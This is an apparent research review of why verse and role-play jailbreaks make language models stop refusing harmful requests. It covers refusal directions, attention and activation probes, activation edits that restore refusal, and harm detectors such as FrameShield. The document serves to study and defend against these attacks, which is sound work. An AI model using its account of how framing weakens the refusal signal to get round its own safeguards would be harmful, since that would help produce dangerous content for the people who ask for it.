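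Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have different directions. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. An internal edit that restores refusal may therefore make the model more cautious in general without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

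Refusal may also depend on only a small part of what the model represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 7B. Swapping more of the moral information changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal leveled off after a single harm signal. If this is right, a model could represent what a poem is requesting and still lack the signal that leads to refusal. However, refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depended on broader moral content, so the finding doesn't hold for every model.

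### What does attention reveal about poems?

When a model generates a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much information it draws from that token. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each, and every head has its own weights, so even a short answer produces a large amount of data. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the attention weights from the first 50 tokens of each answer to the prompt and condensed them into 72 numbers.

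| What they grouped | Groups |
|---|---|
| Phases of the answer (3) | Tokens 1–17, 18–34 and 35–50 |
| Layers (4) | Layer 1, layers 2–5, layers 6–7 and layers 8–40 |
| Types of prompt token (6) | Figurative language, harmful content, scene-setting, technical terms, function words and punctuation |

For each prompt token, the study took the largest attention weight any head gave it, then averaged these weights within each combination of groups. This produced 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 averages. One, for example, is the average attention to figurative language in layers 6–7 during the first 17 tokens of the answer.

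A linear probe trained on these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the answer was unsafe reached only 67.3% for prose and 65.8% for verse. Labeling every answer to a poem as safe would have been right 53% of the time, so the verse probe found only a weak signal. More flexible classifiers did about as well.

The 98.5% result shows that the model processes poems and prose differently, but not that it represents a poem as a poem. The most informative numbers were those for punctuation and function words, which poems and prose use differently. The poems' greater length may also help the probe. Each attention head's weights sum to 1, so the average weight per prompt token is at most 0.05 for a 20-token prompt and about 0.015 for a 66-token prompt. Averaging within groups doesn't remove this difference. Testing the probe on long prose prompts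 would show how much of its accuracy comes from length.

The weak result for safety is even harder to interpret. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model processes poetic form largely separately from harmful content. But they measured attention over 50 tokens of the model's answer, and a person reading those tokens could usually tell a refusal from a set of instructions. The 72 numbers must therefore leave out much of the information about the outcome. The method combines 33 of the 40 layers into one group and keeps only the strongest head for each token, which would hide a few specialized heads.

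Activations seem to predict whether a jailbreak succeeds much better than attention does. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports an AUC of at least 0.97 for activations just before the answer, compared with 0.72 for attention to poems. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random successful jailbreak above a random failed one. The two figures come from different experiments, and the higher one is based on only 50 requests, each repeated in six conditions. When requests repeat, a probe can score well partly by learning which ones tend to succeed.

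Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains a model's behavior. As Sorokoletova and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it doesn't, because very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention has explanatory value when the alternative weights have to be realistic. The poetry study uses attention only to distinguish prompts, so it doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement. But without changing the attention and observing the response, it can't show that attention to verse causes unsafe answers.

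### Where does the harm signal weaken in role-play?

Chowdhury and colleagues measured activations in their role-play study at two places: over the words of the request, and over the tokens that introduce the model's answer. At each place, they subtracted the average activations for the harmless counterparts from those for the harmful requests. Call this difference **r** for plain requests and **d** for requests inside a role-play wrapper. The score is

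(**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

The score measures how much of the original difference remains in its original direction under role-play. If the original difference is **r** = (4, 0) and the difference under role-play is **d** = (3, 2), the score is 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the difference keeps its full strength in that direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. The score is called harmfulness retention when measured over the request and refusal transfer when measured where the answer begins.

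Chowdhury and colleagues took harmful requests that a model refused when they were stated plainly, and grouped them by whether the model still refused them in role-play. The table shows averages over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model and benchmark | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
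| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On AdvBench, the difference kept 75 to 80% of its strength over the request but only 9 to 14% where the answer begins. Even when the model still refused, the difference kept only 26 to 30% there. Most of the weakening therefore happens whether or not the model refuses, and the requests it answers differ by a smaller additional drop.

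The score can fall because the difference shrinks or because it changes direction. In Llama on AdvBench, both happened where the answer begins. The difference shrank to 29% of its original size, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.47. Over the request, the difference barely changed in size, and the similarity was 0.81.

Some of the groups behind these averages are very small. Under one wrapper, Llama kept only 4 of 457 refusals on AdvBench. Qwen3-14B kept none under any wrapper, so it has no comparison group. But the gap persisted when Chowdhury and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 20 kept refusals and used the same reference direction for both outcomes.

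The contrast between the two places is less surprising given that these models process text from left to right. Instructions placed after the request can change the activations where the answer begins, but not those over the request. A long neutral passage might also weaken the difference between harmful and harmless prompts where the answer begins, because the prompts would share more text. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the two places differ in context.

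High harmfulness retention also doesn't prove that the model recognizes the harm. The harmful requests and their counterparts contain different words, and role-play doesn't change those words, so some of the remaining difference over the request may reflect vocabulary alone.

### Can restoring the signal restore refusal?

Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations where the answer begins, leaving the prompt unchanged, to test whether those activations affect refusal. In one test, they restored the part of the difference that role-play had removed. With the best settings, Llama again refused every request it had stopped refusing. Qwen3-14B was less consistent, with refusal on AdvBench rising by 99 points under one wrapper and by 0.2 under another. They chose these settings using the same requests on which they measured the effect, so the results are probably too favorable.

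A second test used requests that had not been used to construct the edit. The prompts included the closing instructions but no persona, and the researchers moved the activations toward their average without the scenario. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 59.2 points in Llama and 74.6 in Gemma, but refusal of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit apparently made Gemma refuse almost anything, as one would expect from the experiments by Joad and colleagues.

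Even before the edit, however, few of the answers to the harmless requests were good. Under one wrapper, 82% of the unedited Gemma's answers to them were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% contained useful help. After an edit to one layer, Gemma refused all of these requests, but 43% of its responses included something useful, such as a safe alternative. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much the edit would reduce helpfulness in ordinary role-play, where the unedited model's answers are presumably better.

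The scenario and the closing instructions in a role-play prompt also seem to weaken refusal through different parts of the model. In Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads with their outputs from the same prompt without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56 points. For the closing instructions, the most effective replacement was in an earlier layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately, and it lowered harmful compliance by 33 points. Replacing randomly chosen heads didn't have comparable effects.

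Training may restore refusal more selectively than a fixed edit. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models so that a harm signal and a refusal signal both activate on harmful requests and neither activates on harmless ones. They applied this both before the answer and during its first 32 tokens. The average attack success rate (ASR) across four kinds of attack fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and over-refusal fell below its original level. Training probably avoided the over-refusal caused by the fixed edits because it explicitly penalized activating the signals on harmless requests, whereas the edits moved the activations in the same direction for every prompt.

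### Separating the goal from the framing

Farzam and colleagues built GoalFrameBench to study rewordings that also change the text of the request. It is a set of 6,269 prompts in which many pairs share either a goal or a framing. They had GPT-4.1 take existing harmful and harmless prompts and write new goals for the same framing and new framings for the same goal. For example, a harmless pair with the same goal could be a polite request for a white bread recipe and a request for the same recipe on behalf of a baker in a novel. Asking how to sharpen a bread knife on behalf of that baker would keep the framing but change the goal.

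They used these pairs to train a small network, ReDAct, that turns a model's activations into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The model itself doesn't change. Training minimizes

*L* = *L*(contrast) + λ₁ · *L*(overlap) + λ₂ · *L*(reconstruction)

The first term makes the goal lists similar for prompts with the same goal and dissimilar for prompts with different goals, and does the same for the framing lists. The second penalizes overlap between the two lists, and the third requires that together they can approximately rebuild the original activations. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap because not every goal fits every framing.

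To check the separation, they calculated how much of the variation in each list depends on which goal or framing a prompt has.

| Model | Goal list, explained by goal (%) | Goal list, explained by framing (%) | Framing list, explained by framing (%) | Framing list, explained by goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 37 | 17 | 26 | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30 | 18 | 29 | 20 |
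| Mistral 7B | 37 | 12 | 23 | 19 |

Each list depends more on its own factor, but the separation is far from complete. Llama's framing list reflects the goal almost as much as the framing, so even if this list predicts refusal, we can't conclude that the framing is responsible.

FrameShield, the detector built on the framing list, learns from the framings of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags prompts whose framing differs too much from these. Its threshold should falsely flag about 5% of similar harmless prompts. On GoalFrameBench, the version that uses the most informative layer classified 74 to 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the model. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, classified 59 to 75% correctly.

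A second comparison, on the benchmark's original harmful prompts, is less convincing. For Mistral 7B, FrameShield had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 score of 0.64, while JBShield had 88% and 0.88. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. If F1 is defined in the usual way, FrameShield's figures are possible only if at most about 16% of the test prompts were harmful, and JBShield's only if at least 40% were. The accuracies therefore seem to come from different mixes of prompts, which matters because even a detector that flags nothing has high accuracy when few prompts are harmful.

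FrameShield also detects unusual framings rather than harmful goals. This should help it generalize to new kinds of harm, but it could also flag a harmless poem. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) instead follow a harm signal through the layers at the prompt's last token. They report that the signal rises steadily for harmful prompts and stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. Their detector averaged an F1 of 0.89 over eight benchmarks on OLMo2 7B.

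Any such detector should be compared with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 38 methods of detecting harm from activations on reworded prompts. At the same false alarm rate, the methods that did better than the model's refusals were all closely tied to the decision to refuse. If models clearly represented harm whenever they failed to refuse, a detector independent of that decision should have done better too. This is some evidence against the view that models generally represent the harm but don't act on it, although a better detector might still find a signal that these methods missed.

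### Do verse and role-play work the same way?

The answer is probably "not entirely", but no published study appears to have measured both with the same internal test. The closest study, by Chua and colleagues, examined successful attacks of three other kinds in Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
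| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong |
| Persona framing | Strong | Weak |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak |

Persona framing matches the role-play results. Verse that replaces explicit words might behave more like the reworded requests, with a weaker harm signal from the start. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) finds the same split in earlier research, where some studies found that jailbreaks weaken the harm signal and others found that harm stays encoded and only refusal weakens.

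In the analysis by Chua and colleagues, the models answered the reworded requests even though the refusal signal was strong, so that signal can't fully determine whether a model refuses. The researchers derived the harm signal by comparing harmful requests in AdvBench with harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The two sets also differ in style, so a rewording could weaken the "harm" signal just by making a request look less like AdvBench.

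Some evidence also suggests that a persona affects refusal in a model's late layers. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, strengthened an internal signal for a compliant persona in two models, which greatly reduced refusal. Blocking the signal in certain late layers restored refusal to about its usual level, while blocking a random direction did not. They conclude that the persona prevents the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. But they changed activations directly, and in Llama more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent, so an ordinary role-play prompt may work differently.

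Literary wording may act at the same point as role-play, where the answer begins. Zhang and colleagues also compared activations at the added harm-related word with activations at the start of the answer. At the added word, the change was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. At the start of the answer, different harm-related words changed the activations in a similar way, and the size of the change predicted refusal much better. In Qwen3.5-4B, words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" moved the activations in the opposite direction from the harm-related words.

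This similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Anything that makes a model stop refusing must eventually change the activations that produce the first words of its answer. Verse and role-play could therefore have similar effects on those activations even if verse had weakened the harm signal much earlier.

Some rewordings fit neither explanation. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) studied harmful requests that keep their meaning but change script, such as Arabic written in Latin letters. Qwen3-4B refused 94% of the requests in Arabic script but only 5% in Latin letters. Yet it picked the correct meaning of the Latin version from four similar options 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model could recover the meaning when tested, but apparently didn't use it when answering normally. Across ten models, 64% of responses to requests in Latin letters were off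 topic, and specific harmful content was rare.

Unlike these requests, poems drew unsafe answers from Qwen3-14B nearly half the time, so the model often did use their meaning. Bin Safi's multiple-choice test would still be useful for verse because it measures comprehension without giving the model a chance to refuse. Having models decode the request before answering also restored some refusal in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script, and the same could be tried with poems.

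An experimenter could compare verse and role-play directly in Qwen3-14B, which both ablation studies tested. They would write each harmful request and its harmless counterpart in plain prose, in verse and inside a role-play wrapper, then measure the harm signal over the request and at the start of the answer. If verse works like role-play, the signal should stay strong over the poem and weaken only at the start of the answer. If verse works mainly by leaving out explicit words, the signal should already be weak by the end of the poem, and putting those words back should restore it.
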